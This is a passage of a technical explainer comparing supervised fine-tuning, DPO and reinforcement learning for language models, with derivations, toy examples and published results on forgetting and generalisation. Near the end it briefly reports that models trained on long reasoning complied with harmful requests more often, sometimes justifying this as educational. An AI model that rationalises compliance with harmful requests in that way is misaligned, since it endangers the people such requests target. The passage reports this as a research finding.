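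∇ ln π(y* | x) = Σ π(y | x) × [1(y = y*) / π(y | x)] × ∇ ln π(y | x),

where 1(y = y*) is 1 if the answer matches the reference exactly and 0 otherwise. The bracket is the implicit reward. It is zero for every answer except the reference, even one that differs by a comma, and it is larger the less likely the model was to give the reference answer. When C is the demonstration, the model samples it one time in ten and the implicit reward is 10. For a 100-token demonstration in which each token has a probability of 0.9, the implicit reward is about 38,000.

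The formula shows that SFT pushes hard on unlikely tokens, while a policy gradient with an exact-match reward hardly moves them. Wu and colleagues attribute SFT's tendency to overfit to the division by π, which they say can make gradients excessively large. Estimating the SFT gradient by sampling from the model would give wildly varying results, but SFT uses the demonstration directly, and the gradient for the correct token's logit is 1 minus its probability, which cannot exceed 1.

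Their remedy, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), multiplies each token's loss by the model's current probability for that token, treated as a constant when computing the gradient. This cancels the division, so training follows the gradient of the token's probability instead of its logarithm. For the demonstration of C, the gradient shrinks from (−0.6, −0.3, +0.9) to (−0.06, −0.03, +0.09), which is exactly the policy gradient when C is the only good answer. For longer answers the match is only approximate, because DFT weights each token by its own probability. An exact match would require weighting by the probability of the whole answer, which is too small to use.

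*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested DFT on medical questions as well as mathematics. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Experiment | Before training | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 maths solutions, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (Wu and colleagues) | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
| Better maths solutions, same model (Wu and colleagues) | 15.9 | 29.2 | 38.2 |
| 10,000 medical questions, Llama 2 7B (Zhu and colleagues) | 31.4 | 33.4 | 29.2 |
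| 100,000 medical questions, Llama 2 7B (Zhu and colleagues) | 31.4 | 35.7 | 38.1 |

In mathematics, DFT did much better than SFT. But SFT gained 11 points when a stronger model had written the solutions and training ran for three passes instead of one, so the loss was not the only weakness of the original runs. Training with DFT on 10,000 medical questions made the model worse. A token that states a fact new to the model is likely to have a low probability, and DFT gives such tokens almost no weight. Wu and colleagues suggest that ordinary SFT may remain best for factual knowledge.

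Zhu and colleagues attribute the failure to a feedback loop: DFT concentrates on demonstrations to which the model already assigns high probability, and this raises their probability further. They added a KL penalty to keep the model near its starting point, which raised accuracy on the small medical dataset to 42.0%. *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) describes using this version of DFT to fine-tune a model with 744 billion parameters.

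### One gradient with two parts

In some methods, RL and SFT are two terms of the same gradient. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, train models to write out reasoning z before an answer. Their dataset contains a reference answer a* but no reasoning. The model samples its own reasoning, and the reward is ln π(a* | x, z), the log-probability that it then gives to the reference answer. Both the choice of reasoning and the reward depend on the model's parameters, so the gradient has two terms:

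∇J = average over z of [ln π(a* | x, z) × ∇ ln π(z | x) + ∇ ln π(a* | x, z)].

The first term is REINFORCE applied to the reasoning, which nobody demonstrated. The second is SFT on the reference answer.

On mathematics problems with short answers, this reward roughly matched or beat a reward of 1 for a correct answer. On long answers that no program could check, it did about as well as SFT. In that setting, the models' reasoning shrank early in training and stayed very short. This left little for the REINFORCE term to act on, so the method had largely turned into SFT.

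### The best policy under the KL penalty

The policies above came from following a gradient. For the KL-penalised objective in RLHF, a short derivation gives the best policy directly. For one prompt, the objective is

Σ π(y) × {r(y) − β ln [π(y) / π_ref(y)]}.

Since r(y) = β ln exp(r(y)/β), the reward can go inside the logarithm:

−β Σ π(y) × ln {π(y) / [π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)]}.

The terms π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) do not sum to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing each by their total, Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), gives a proper distribution:

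π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Let π* be the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then divided by Z so that the probabilities sum to 1. The objective can be written as β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is smallest when π = π*, so π* is the best policy.

At β = 1, the three-answer model's weights are 0.6, 0.3 × e = 0.815 and 0.1 × e = 0.272, which sum to 1.687. Dividing each weight by that sum gives the second row of this table.

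| β | A (bad) | B (good) | C (good) | Expected reward | KL from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.12 |
| 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Close to 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.92 |

B stays three times as likely as C in every row, because equal rewards multiply both probabilities by the same factor. As β approaches zero, the best policy approaches the mixture that rejection sampling produces.

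Supervised learning also has π* as its optimum if a developer samples answers from the reference model and weights each answer's SFT loss by exp(r/β). With β = 0.25, a good answer gets about 55 times the weight of a bad one. *DRIFT*, a method for training on multi-turn conversations, uses this equivalence to generate its samples separately from training.

### Why RL without the penalty can collapse

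Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the answers with the highest reward. If B scores 1 and C scores 0.99, the best policy never gives C. With a penalty of β = 0.1, it gives C about 23% of the time.

If B and C score exactly the same, any mixture of them is equally good, but the policy gradient still widens B's lead. Suppose the model follows the expected gradient in very small steps. By the time A's probability has fallen to 5%, B's has reached 87% and C's has dropped from 10% to 8%. As training continues, C's probability tends towards zero.

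A language model that gives every user the same poem has lost variety, which the reward did not measure, whereas a chess program can play the same winning move every time without losing anything.

### Reading the penalty as Bayesian updating

Tomasz Korbak, Ethan Perez and Christopher Buckley argued in 2022 that Bayesian inference describes KL-penalised training better than RL does. Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of some evidence, then rescales the result to give a posterior probability. The formula for π* has the same form, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood.

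Subtracting the highest reward from every score keeps each likelihood at or below 1, as required, without changing π*. At β = 0.25, the likelihoods in the three-answer example are e⁻⁴, or 0.018, for A and 1 for B and C. Each can be read as the probability that a judge would accept that answer. Multiplying by the prior gives 0.011, 0.3 and 0.1, and rescaling gives (0.03, 0.73, 0.24), the probability of each answer given that the judge accepted it. RL training lowers KL(π‖π*). Statisticians call this variational inference, which means fitting a tractable distribution to a posterior.

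On this reading, the penalty is the prior, rather than a fix for a flawed RL objective. It preserves C because no evidence counts against C. Korbak and colleagues conclude more broadly that developers should first decide which distribution they want and then choose a method for approximating it, such as RL.

The comparison with Bayesian updating is weakest at β, because a developer chooses it, whereas in a real Bayesian update the evidence determines how far the probabilities move. If two answers' Bradley–Terry scores differ by 1, the odds that a labeller prefers the better answer are 2.7 to 1. With β = 1, π* multiplies the ratio of the two answers' probabilities by the same 2.7. With β = 0.1, a value that Ahmadian and colleagues used, it multiplies the ratio by e¹⁰, about 22,000, as if ten independent observations had each favoured the better answer by 2.7 to 1. The formula has the form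 of Bayes' rule, but at such settings the posterior is far more concentrated than the labellers' choices justify.

### From a reward to a classification loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford University published in 2023, trains on human comparisons without a reward model or sampling. Its derivation starts from the formula for π*.

1. Solve the formula for the reward. Taking logarithms of π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x) gives

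   r(x, y) = β ln [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β ln Z(x).

Any reward function can therefore be written in terms of its best policy. The obstacle is Z(x), a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute for a language model.

2. Put this reward into the Bradley–Terry model, which depends only on the difference between two scores. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so both scores contain the same β ln Z(x), and it cancels:

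   r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β ln [π*(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β ln [π*(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)].

3. Replace the unknown π* with the model in training, π, and call the resulting difference m. The loss for a pair in which a labeller preferred y_w to y_l is −ln σ(m).

DPO's loss is the reward model's loss with the score replaced by a log-ratio between the policy and the reference model. DPO trains the language model as a classifier that predicts which of two answers a labeller chose, and a language model that predicts those choices correctly is also the best policy for the reward those choices reflect.

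The three-answer example shows the cancellation. At β = 0.25, the best policy gives B a log-ratio term of 0.25 × ln(0.73/0.3), or about 0.22, and A a term of about −0.78. Each term is the original reward (1 for B, 0 for A) minus β ln Z, which is about 0.78, so the difference between them is still 1.

Each DPO update moves the parameters along

β × (1 − σ(m)) × [∇ ln π(y_w | x) − ∇ ln π(y_l | x)].

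The bracket is an SFT step towards the preferred answer minus an SFT step towards the rejected one. The factor in front shrinks as the model learns to classify the pair correctly. For B preferred to A, the bracket is (−0.6, +0.7, −0.1) − (+0.4, −0.3, −0.1) = (−1, +1, 0), so C's logit does not move, whereas SFT on a demonstration of B would have lowered it. In a language model, answers share parameters, so the update is less confined to the two answers being compared.

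### Is DPO reinforcement learning?

The DPO loss is a supervised loss, but its derivation begins with an RL objective, and researchers disagree about how to classify the method. Wu and colleagues call it offline RL. Jiang and colleagues accept that RL can be offline, but in their survey they use the term "RL" only for online training, in which the model learns from its own generations. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, classifies methods by their learning objective, so it counts fitting a policy to action labels as supervised learning even if the policy collected the data itself.

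The table applies three possible definitions of RL to five methods.

| Method | Does it aim at high expected reward? | Does it train on the current model's answers? | Does it use a standard RL algorithm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on demonstrations | No | No | No |
| Rejection sampling | Yes, through a lower bound | At the start of each batch | No |
| RLHF with PPO | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DPO on a fixed dataset | Yes | No | No |
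| DPO on newly sampled pairs | Yes | Yes | No |

If we define RL by its objective, meaning what perfect training would produce, then DPO is RL because it targets the same policy as PPO. But this definition is hard to keep narrow, since even SFT on demonstrations becomes RL if someone adds a reward for matching the reference, as Wu and colleagues do.

RL can be defined by its data source, as training on feedback about the model's own current answers, which lets it learn from the mistakes it makes now. Under this definition, DPO on a fixed dataset is not RL, because the training data doesn't include people's judgments of the model's current answers. Training with the same loss becomes RL if developers sample new pairs from the model and have them judged. This definition excludes learning from hospital records, which researchers routinely call offline RL.

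DPO is supervised learning if we define the two categories by algorithm. This definition is useful to an engineer, who can run DPO without sampling during training and without a value network. But RL algorithms can also be written as supervised losses. *Q-SFT* recasts Q-learning, a standard RL method that estimates the future reward of each action, as modified supervised fine-tuning in which token probabilities serve as those estimates.

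The feedback in DPO resembles RL feedback, because a comparison shows which of two answers is better without supplying the right one, and both may be poor. DPO on a fixed dataset is thus closest to the hospital example, with evaluative feedback on actions that someone else may have chosen. Whether DPO is called RL matters most when people draw conclusions from the label. The argument that RL lets a model discover new solutions depends on where the samples come from, so it does not apply to DPO on a fixed dataset. An argument that maximising reward makes a model behave in a certain way should apply to DPO too, since the objective is the same.

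### When equal optima give different models

PPO and DPO reach the same best policy if the Bradley–Terry model is correct, there are unlimited comparisons covering all the relevant answers, the network can represent that policy, and training finds it. None of these conditions holds exactly in practice.

Even in the three-answer example, the data can fail to cover every answer. Suppose β is 0.25 and the dataset compares only A and B, with labellers preferring B 73% of the time, as the rewards predict. DPO fits these comparisons perfectly by raising B's logit by 2 and lowering A's by 2. This gives a policy of (0.03, 0.92, 0.04), whereas the best policy is (0.03, 0.73, 0.24). Both have the same low loss because no comparison includes C. A reward model trained on the same data would also have no direct evidence about C, but PPO would sample C and learn from the score the model gave it. PPO would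 then get closer to the best policy than DPO if the reward model generalised well, but end up further away if it scored C too high.

Finite data can also remove the effect of the penalty. If every labeller in the dataset prefers B to A, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between them widens, and it is lowest when A has a probability of zero, whatever the value of β. The reward model's loss also keeps falling as the gap widens, but developers usually stop training the reward model while the gap is still finite, and β then limits how far the policy moves.

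A network too small to represent π* can only approximate it, and the best approximation depends on the order of the KL divergence. Suppose π* is (0, 0.75, 0.25) and the model can give only one answer. RL minimizes KL(π‖π*), so it would choose B, where the divergence is 0.29. Weighted SFT minimizes KL(π*‖π), which is infinite whichever answer the model chooses. When the network is less limited than this, RL still tends to drop some good answers, while SFT tends to spread probability over everything in the data, including answers between the good ones.

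Training may still fail to find the best policy. If the example includes answer D, the one-in-a-million answer with a reward of 10, the best policy at β = 0.25 gives D almost all the time, because the reward contributes a factor of e⁴⁰, which far outweighs D's rarity. PPO would probably never sample D and would stop at B and C. DPO would also miss D unless the dataset included it.

Wu and colleagues compared several methods on one small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, using rewards for correct answers to math problems. The offline methods used four sampled answers to each of 100,000 questions, and filtering kept about 140,000 correct answers. Average accuracy across five tests rose from 15.9% before training to the levels below.

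| Method | New samples during training? | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | No | 23.2% |
| SFT on the correct answers | No | 24.0% |
| PPO | Yes | 28.7% |
| GRPO | Yes | 32.0% |
| DFT on the correct answers | No | 35.4% |

SFT on the correct answers starts from the same gradient as REINFORCE, up to the factor p, yet it finished 8 points behind GRPO. One possible reason is that GRPO draws new samples during training, and it also learns from incorrect answers. DFT had neither advantage, since it used a supervised loss on a fixed set of correct answers, but it still scored highest. The ranking may not hold elsewhere, because the experiment used a single small model and the learning rate for SFT and DFT was 50 times that for the other methods.

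## What training on the model's own answers adds

Developers of the most capable language models usually train them on fresh samples from the model, although generating and scoring those samples takes much more computation than training on a fixed dataset. With verifiable rewards, this helps because a program checks each new answer, and the result is information that the training data did not contain. The benefit is harder to explain with human preferences, because the scores come from a reward model that developers fitted to comparisons they already had.

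### No new human judgements

Swamy and colleagues state the puzzle using the data processing inequality, a result from information theory that processing data can lose information about its source but cannot add any. A reward model is a processed version of the labellers' comparisons, so its scores for new samples contain no further human judgement. DPO fits the language model to the comparisons directly, so it should do at least as well as a method that trains a reward model first.

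They then prove that, under certain assumptions, both routes lead to the same policy. Suppose the reward model's score for an answer is always ln π(y | x), the answer's log-probability under some policy that the language model could represent. Fitting these scores to the comparisons selects one policy, π̂. The RL stage then finds the policy that maximizes the average score plus entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability. By the same reasoning that gave the formula for π*, this policy is proportional to exp(score). Since exp(ln π̂) is π̂, RL returns the policy already fitted in the reward model. If π̂ is (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), for example, the scores are −1.61, −0.69 and −1.20, and exponentiating them gives (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) again.

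The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The reward model can represent exactly the reward functions that policies imply through their log-probabilities.
- Training finds the exact optimum at every stage.
- There is no reference model. A second version of the theorem includes one, but assumes in return that the language model can represent the policies that would be best if nothing restricted the choice.

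Matching the reward model to the policy in this way has some basis in practice, because developers usually build both from the same network and change only the last layer.

The result holds however few comparisons there are and whichever answers they cover. It implies that DPO and RLHF have the same set of best policies, but training can still settle on different policies from that set. This happened in the example where DPO and PPO ended up with different policies because no comparison included C. The comparisons did not determine C's score, so many policies fit them equally well.

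SPIN trains on pairs in which the preferred answer is a person's demonstration and the rejected one is the model's own. Swamy and colleagues show that in a simplified version of SPIN, the expected update is identical to that of SFT. This is because the average of ∇ ln π over the model's own samples is zero, which is also why subtracting a baseline from the reward doesn't change the expected policy gradient. Sampling answers and treating them all as equally bad therefore adds nothing on average. Any benefit from sampling has to come from scores that distinguish some samples from others.

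### Online training wins with the same data

Swamy and colleagues tested the theory on human preferences, using OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries and language models from the Pythia family. They used DPO for both kinds of training, so that a difference in optimisers could not affect the result. The offline runs trained on the human comparisons. The online runs had these steps:

1. Train a reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same SFT checkpoint, with one extra layer to output the score.
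2. Sample 25 summaries for each prompt from the SFT model or from the finished offline DPO model.
3. Rank the 25 with the reward model and keep the best and the worst as a pair.
4. Train on these pairs with DPO, using the same settings as in the offline runs.

This is a single round of sampling, whereas PPO draws new samples throughout training. Even so, GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the online models' summaries across three training seeds. When Swamy and colleagues varied the number of human comparisons, online training from the SFT model stayed ahead by 10 to 12 percentage points.

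Extra updates do not explain the lead, because offline and online training from the SFT checkpoint took the same number of gradient steps. A round of online training also improved the finished offline model, and by more than a second pass through the human comparisons did. To rule out that online training merely matched GPT-4o's preferences, the team also measured the objective that both methods are supposed to optimise, which combines the likelihood of the human data with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The extra online round improved this objective too. At least one of the theorem's assumptions must therefore fail in practice.

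### Explanations that fall short

Many researchers think feedback on the answers a model currently gives is more useful than feedback on other answers. Tang and colleagues reached this conclusion in 2024 after ruling out several alternatives. Swamy and colleagues object that this does not explain how the benefit arises, since the feedback comes from a reward model trained on the old answers. With unlimited computing power, someone could compute the best policy for that reward model without sampling.

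A better-supported explanation is that DPO compares the policy with the reference model only on answers in the dataset, so it has little control over other answers. Song and colleagues proved in 2024 that, for this reason, offline methods need comparisons covering a wider range of answers. This probably explains some of the gap, but in other experiments, adding a KL penalty on the model's own samples to DPO did not close it completely. Moreover, the online and offline methods in the summarisation runs used the same form of regularisation.

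Redundant samples might also make a good policy easier to find, just as filling in more squares of a Sudoku makes it easier to solve even if the original squares already determine the solution. Swamy and colleagues tested this by adding prompts from the SFT dataset to the online stage, which nearly tripled its training data but barely changed the win rate.

Another possibility is that reward models make better use of varied data than policies do. The human comparisons covered summaries from many models, so the team built a narrower dataset using only the SFT model's summaries. GPT-4o chose the winners, so these runs concern its preferences rather than people's. Online training from the SFT model now only matched offline DPO, but adding an online round after offline DPO still helped.

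Finally, a reward model may be more accurate than a policy on unfamiliar answers. The team compared three ways of scoring a summary: an ordinary reward model, which gives the whole summary one score; a sum of token log-probabilities; and DPO's log-ratio to the reference model. The ordinary reward model predicted held-out human choices best, and DPO's log-ratio predicted them worst. The ranking was the same when each method was used to pick the best of several new samples. This supports the explanation but leaves open why the ordinary reward model was more accurate even on familiar kinds of summary, since all three scorers started from the same network and learned from the same comparisons.

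### When judging is easier to learn than writing

Swamy and colleagues propose a generation-verification gap as the explanation, meaning that recognising a good answer is simpler than producing one. In their example of a maze, a scorer can recognise a good route by checking that it reaches the goal without crossing a wall, but a policy needs to know the right direction at every cell. Their argument is about what a network can learn from a limited number of comparisons, unlike the earlier argument that human labellers can judge a sonnet more easily than write one.

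The proposal assumes that the reward explaining people's choices is simpler than the policy that maximises it, and that training needs fewer examples to find simple functions than complex ones, even in a large network. If both hold, the reward model learns a fairly simple score, and RL finds the policy that maximises it. DPO instead searches among all policies, including many that fit the comparisons but are not optimal for any simple reward.

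DPO cannot take the same shortcut because it learns a probability for each token. The right probability for the first token of an answer depends on the scores of every answer that could follow it. DPO therefore has to learn the result of this calculation, while a reward model only has to learn the scores. The theorem's two optima still coincide in principle, but DPO needs more comparisons to get near them. With unlimited comparisons, the advantage of online training should disappear.

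Some of the evidence comes from varying the size of the reward model. A reward model much smaller than the language model was nearly as good at choosing the best of several summaries as one of the same size, and a much larger one was no better. One would expect this if judging summaries is fairly simple.

Swamy and colleagues then looked for tasks without a gap, where online training should lose its advantage. In one, the models wrote two-word summaries, which require almost no planning. GPT-4o supplied the preferences because no human comparisons existed. An online round improved the win rate over offline DPO by at most about 1 percentage point.

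The other test kept summaries at their usual length but changed the reward to ROUGE-L, which roughly counts how many words of a human-written reference summary appear in the model's summary in the same order. To score summaries this way, a network would need to store the reference summary for each prompt, and it could then write the highest-scoring summary by copying the reference. Online training did not improve the score. A second pass of offline DPO raised it slightly, so the models still had room to improve.

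Both results fit the proposal, but they could have other explanations. Two-word summaries may leave less room for any method to improve. In the ROUGE-L test, a reward model that has not memorised the references will be poor at scoring new summaries, and nobody would expect online training with such a model to help. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this hypothesis than against its rivals. Their experiments cover only summarising, and they have not yet tested the prediction that online training should help more on tasks that need long-range planning.

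### Learning a task without losing others

Training on a model's own answers also helps the model retain what it has already learned. Networks that learn a new task often get worse at old ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared forgetting after SFT and after RL with verifiable rewards. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. The RL runs used only a reward for success, without a KL penalty, so the objective did not penalize the model for moving away from its starting point.

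For the SFT runs in mathematics, DeepSeek-R1 wrote up to 16 solutions to each problem, and the team kept one that reached the right answer. GPT-4o supplied the chemistry answers in the same way. The team measured forgetting in the language models with six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, programming and instruction following. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs.

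RL models improved on the new task with almost no loss on the old ones. SFT models reached similar accuracy on the new task but lost old abilities, most severely in mathematics. In chemistry, SFT produced the same kind of trade-off whether the model had 3, 7 or 14 billion parameters.

Shenfeld and colleagues then found that the best predictor of forgetting, whatever the training method, was KL(π₀‖π), the divergence of the trained model π from the starting model π₀, measured on prompts from the new task. This measure is convenient because computing it doesn't require testing the old abilities.

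To study this with less compute, they built a toy task from images of handwritten digits. The network had to name a digit with the same parity as the one shown, so any even digit was correct for a 4. Like a request for a poem, this task has many equally good answers. The network had also learned to recognise items of clothing, and the team measured how much of that ability it lost.

A curve relating KL divergence to forgetting explained 96% of the variation in forgetting between runs (R² = 0.96), and RL and SFT runs fell on the same curve. Measures of how far the network's weights had moved did much worse, with R² between 0.34 and 0.58. In the language models, the KL curve had an R² of 0.71, which is still a strong relationship. The team attributes the unexplained variation to measurement noise.

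If forgetting depends on the distance from the starting model, SFT on the right data should forget as little as RL. In the toy task, the team could calculate, for each image, the distribution over correct digits that was closest to the starting model's own predictions. SFT on labels drawn from this distribution forgot less than RL. SFT on data generated by an RL-trained model matched RL's trade-off. RL's advantage therefore seems to come from the answers it trains on, and SFT can have the same advantage if someone can supply those answers.

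### Own answers or wrong answers?

RL differs from SFT on demonstrations in two ways that could reduce forgetting. It trains on the model's own answers, and it learns from wrong answers as well as right ones. Song Lai and colleagues also found in 2025 that RL forgets less, and according to *RL's Razor*, they attributed this to learning from wrong answers. *RL's Razor* tested four methods on the chemistry task to separate the two factors.

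| Source of the answers | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The current model | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | GRPO |
| Other models | SFT | SimPO |

SimPO is an offline preference method similar to DPO but without a reference model. It behaved like SFT, while REINFORCE behaved like GRPO. REINFORCE and GRPO, the two methods that used the model's own answers, reached a given accuracy with a much smaller KL divergence and forgot less, whether or not they used wrong answers.

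It makes sense that REINFORCE and GRPO behave alike, because negative examples mainly reduce noise when the model trains on fresh samples. (GRPO also rescales each prompt's advantages, which changes how much weight different prompts receive.) The comparison between SFT and SimPO is weaker evidence against Lai's account because SimPO's wrong answers came from another model, so the comparison did not test what happens when a model learns offline from its own mistakes.

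Evidence from model merging supports a mixture of causes. Merging combines the weights of models trained on different tasks into one model, and works badly if the tasks have changed the same weights in conflicting ways. In *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B on five tasks with verifiable rewards and merged them in pairs. With one merging method, SFT models lost an average of 19% of their performance, compared with 7.1% for RL models. In mathematics, the overall size of the weight change was 6.5 for SFT, 2.36 for SFT on the model's own correct samples, and 0.78 for RL.

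Switching to the model's own samples thus removed most of the excess change, but RL still changed the weights only a third as much. The study attributes the remaining difference partly to negative examples and partly to RL updates shrinking as the model improves. The average size of the advantage cannot exceed the standard deviation of the reward, which for pass-or-fail scores is 0.5 when half of the attempts pass and about 0.1 when 99% pass. However, the SFT gradient on a token also shrinks as the model's probability for that token approaches 1. Weight changes also predicted forgetting poorly in the toy task, so these figures do not settle the dispute with Lai.

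### Does RL find the nearest good policy?

Shenfeld and colleagues back up their experiments with a theorem. When rewards are 0 or 1, they argue, the policy gradient converges to the closest of all the policies that always succeed, meaning the one with the smallest KL(π‖π₀). Their proof treats training as repeated rounds of two operations:

1. Filter: remove the failures from the current model's answers. Of all distributions that contain only good answers, the filtered one is closest to the current model.
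2. Refit: train the model towards the filtered distribution.

In the three-answer example, filtering (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) gives (0, 0.75, 0.25), which has a KL divergence of ln 2.5, or 0.92, from the starting model. No other distribution over B and C is closer. If the refit is exact, the model reaches this distribution after one round, and further rounds don't change it.

A plain policy gradient step does not refit the model exactly. With a step size of 1, the new probabilities are about (0.50, 0.38, 0.11), which makes B 3.4 times as likely as C instead of 3 times. Filtering preserves this new ratio, but each further gradient step widens it, so the policy approaches (0, 1, 0), with a KL divergence of 1.20.

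The example violates the theorem's assumption about refitting. The detailed version of the theorem requires either an exact refit in every round or errors whose sum over all rounds is finite. Here, each round's error is at least as large as A's remaining probability, which eventually falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps. The errors therefore have no finite sum, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge a separate problem, that neural networks generally do not form the kind of family of distributions the theorem assumes. The three-answer model does not have that problem, because its logits can produce any mixture of the answers, either exactly or as closely as required.

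The table shows where different kinds of training end in the example.

| Training | Final policy | KL from the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on demonstrations of C | (0, 0, 1) | 2.30 |
| Plain policy gradient, continued indefinitely | (0, 1, 0) | 1.20 |
| SFT on equal numbers of B and C | (0, 0.5, 0.5) | 1.06 |
| Filtering with an exact refit | (0, 0.75, 0.25) | 0.92 |

RL ends much closer to the starting model than SFT on an answer the model rarely gives, but SFT on an even mixture of good answers ends closer still. RL departs less from the theorem if it is stopped early. When the policy gradient has reduced A's probability to 5%, the KL divergence is about 0.79, while the lowest possible value with that much probability on good answers is 0.70. RL therefore tends to find a nearby solution, but not reliably the nearest one.

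The theorem is also about minimising KL(π‖π₀), whereas the reverse divergence, KL(π₀‖π), best predicted forgetting. The reverse divergence is infinite for any policy that never gives A. The choice made little difference in the toy task, where the two divergences predicted forgetting with R² values of 0.93 and 0.96.

### "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes"

Tianzhe Chu and colleagues made a broader claim in the title of their 2025 paper, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. One of their tasks was General Points, a card game in which a model must combine the numbers on four cards to make 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In a later test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13. SFT models did well under the training rule but poorly under the new one, while RL models started from an SFT checkpoint handled the change better. The rewards were verifiable, since a program can check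 the arithmetic.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, repeated this experiment and added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They suspected that the SFT models failed because every training prompt contained the same instructions, so training never required the output to depend on them. To check, they built a fake version of Sokoban in which the prompts said to answer with numbers but the scoring program accepted only the old commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". An SFT model based on Qwen succeeded 93% of the time in this version, so it could still solve the puzzle but was not following the new instructions.

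As a remedy, Lin and colleagues varied the prompts. In each training example, they replaced the four commands with random words and explained in the prompt what each word meant. They also tried adding written reasoning to the demonstrations. The table gives the Qwen model's success rates in Sokoban. The hardest puzzles have a larger grid and two boxes instead of the one used in training.

| Training | Original commands | Renamed commands | Hardest puzzles |
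|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 98% | 0% | 19% |
| SFT on answers, varied prompts | 91% | 84–92% | 9% |
| SFT with reasoning, varied prompts | 100% | 97–100% | 40% |
| RL after brief SFT | 90% | 55–76% | 10% |

Varied prompts helped SFT handle new instructions, and written reasoning helped it with harder puzzles. With both, SFT did better than RL on nearly every test in the two games. The main exception was a five-card version of General Points, where RL on a Llama model scored 37% and SFT scored 23%.

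These results refute the claim that SFT can only memorise, but they are less informative about which method is better. The RL baseline was weak in places. For example, the Llama model trained with RL solved only 43% of Sokoban puzzles like those it had trained on. The reasoning in the best SFT data also came from a Qwen3 model that the team had first trained with RL on the same two games.

### How long to train

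Short training can make SFT look worse than it is. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics solutions with long reasoning. A larger Qwen3 model had written the solutions, and a program had checked their answers. After one pass through the data, the model was much better at mathematics but only slightly better in other subjects, and it was worse at following instructions, as earlier studies of SFT had found.

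With eight passes of training, however, scores outside mathematics often fell at first, then recovered and rose above those of the untrained model. The answers became very long during the dip and shorter again as accuracy recovered. The next table gives accuracy in percent for three schedules of 640 updates each.

| Training | Competition maths | Programming | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|
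| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 |
| 20,480 examples, one pass | 48.0 | 45.4 | 46.8 |
| About 2,500 examples, eight passes | 61.7 | 51.7 | 59.9 |
| 20,480 examples, eight passes | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 |

The runs in the second and third rows process the same number of examples in total, so repetition itself seems to help with long reasoning. The run in the last row uses batches eight times as large, so it processes more text. This fits the InstructGPT team's experience with extra passes. But performance fell, even in mathematics, with 16 passes and a high learning rate that never decreased.

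The content of the demonstrations mattered too. Training on lower-quality mathematics solutions reduced the science score to 38.4%, below the untrained model's score, while training on worked solutions to a simple arithmetic game raised it to 53.0%. The game teaches no science, so the model probably learned general habits such as checking its work and going back after a mistake. Smaller models gained much less from the same data and tended to copy the length of the reasoning without its benefits.

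Despite the improvement, models trained on long reasoning complied with harmful requests more often than before, sometimes after reasoning that the answer was for educational purposes. Training on the same solutions with the reasoning removed did much less damage. These results are evidence about how far SFT can transfer, but they don't compare SFT directly with RL.

A less favourable view of SFT remains common. A survey by Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, still lists limited generalisation among the intrinsic limits of standard SFT. It cites Wu and colleagues for this, although SFT did much better in their own experiments with better data and longer training.

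### Matching the number of answers

RL usually trains on far more answers than the SFT runs it is compared with. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to correct for this in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with GRPO, sampling eight answers per problem, and the model's average score on twelve tests of general reasoning outside mathematics rose from 33.8 to 43.8. The SFT runs used the same problems, with answers from either the RL-trained model or the larger Qwen3-14B.

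With one correct answer per problem, about 15,000 in all, SFT matched RL in mathematics but fell behind on general reasoning. Hou and colleagues then enlarged the SFT dataset in two steps:

- Matching the number of correct answers that RL had sampled for each problem gave about 39,000 examples. General reasoning came close to the RL model's level.
- Matching the total number of answers, by adding about 98,000 incorrect ones, gave about 138,000 examples. SFT now equalled or slightly exceeded RL.

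Wrong answers help even though the loss treats every example as right, which is surprising. Hou and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong solutions contain correct steps before the final mistake. They also found that larger datasets included more of the rarer solution methods, and that models trained on these datasets used those methods more often and more successfully on other subjects.

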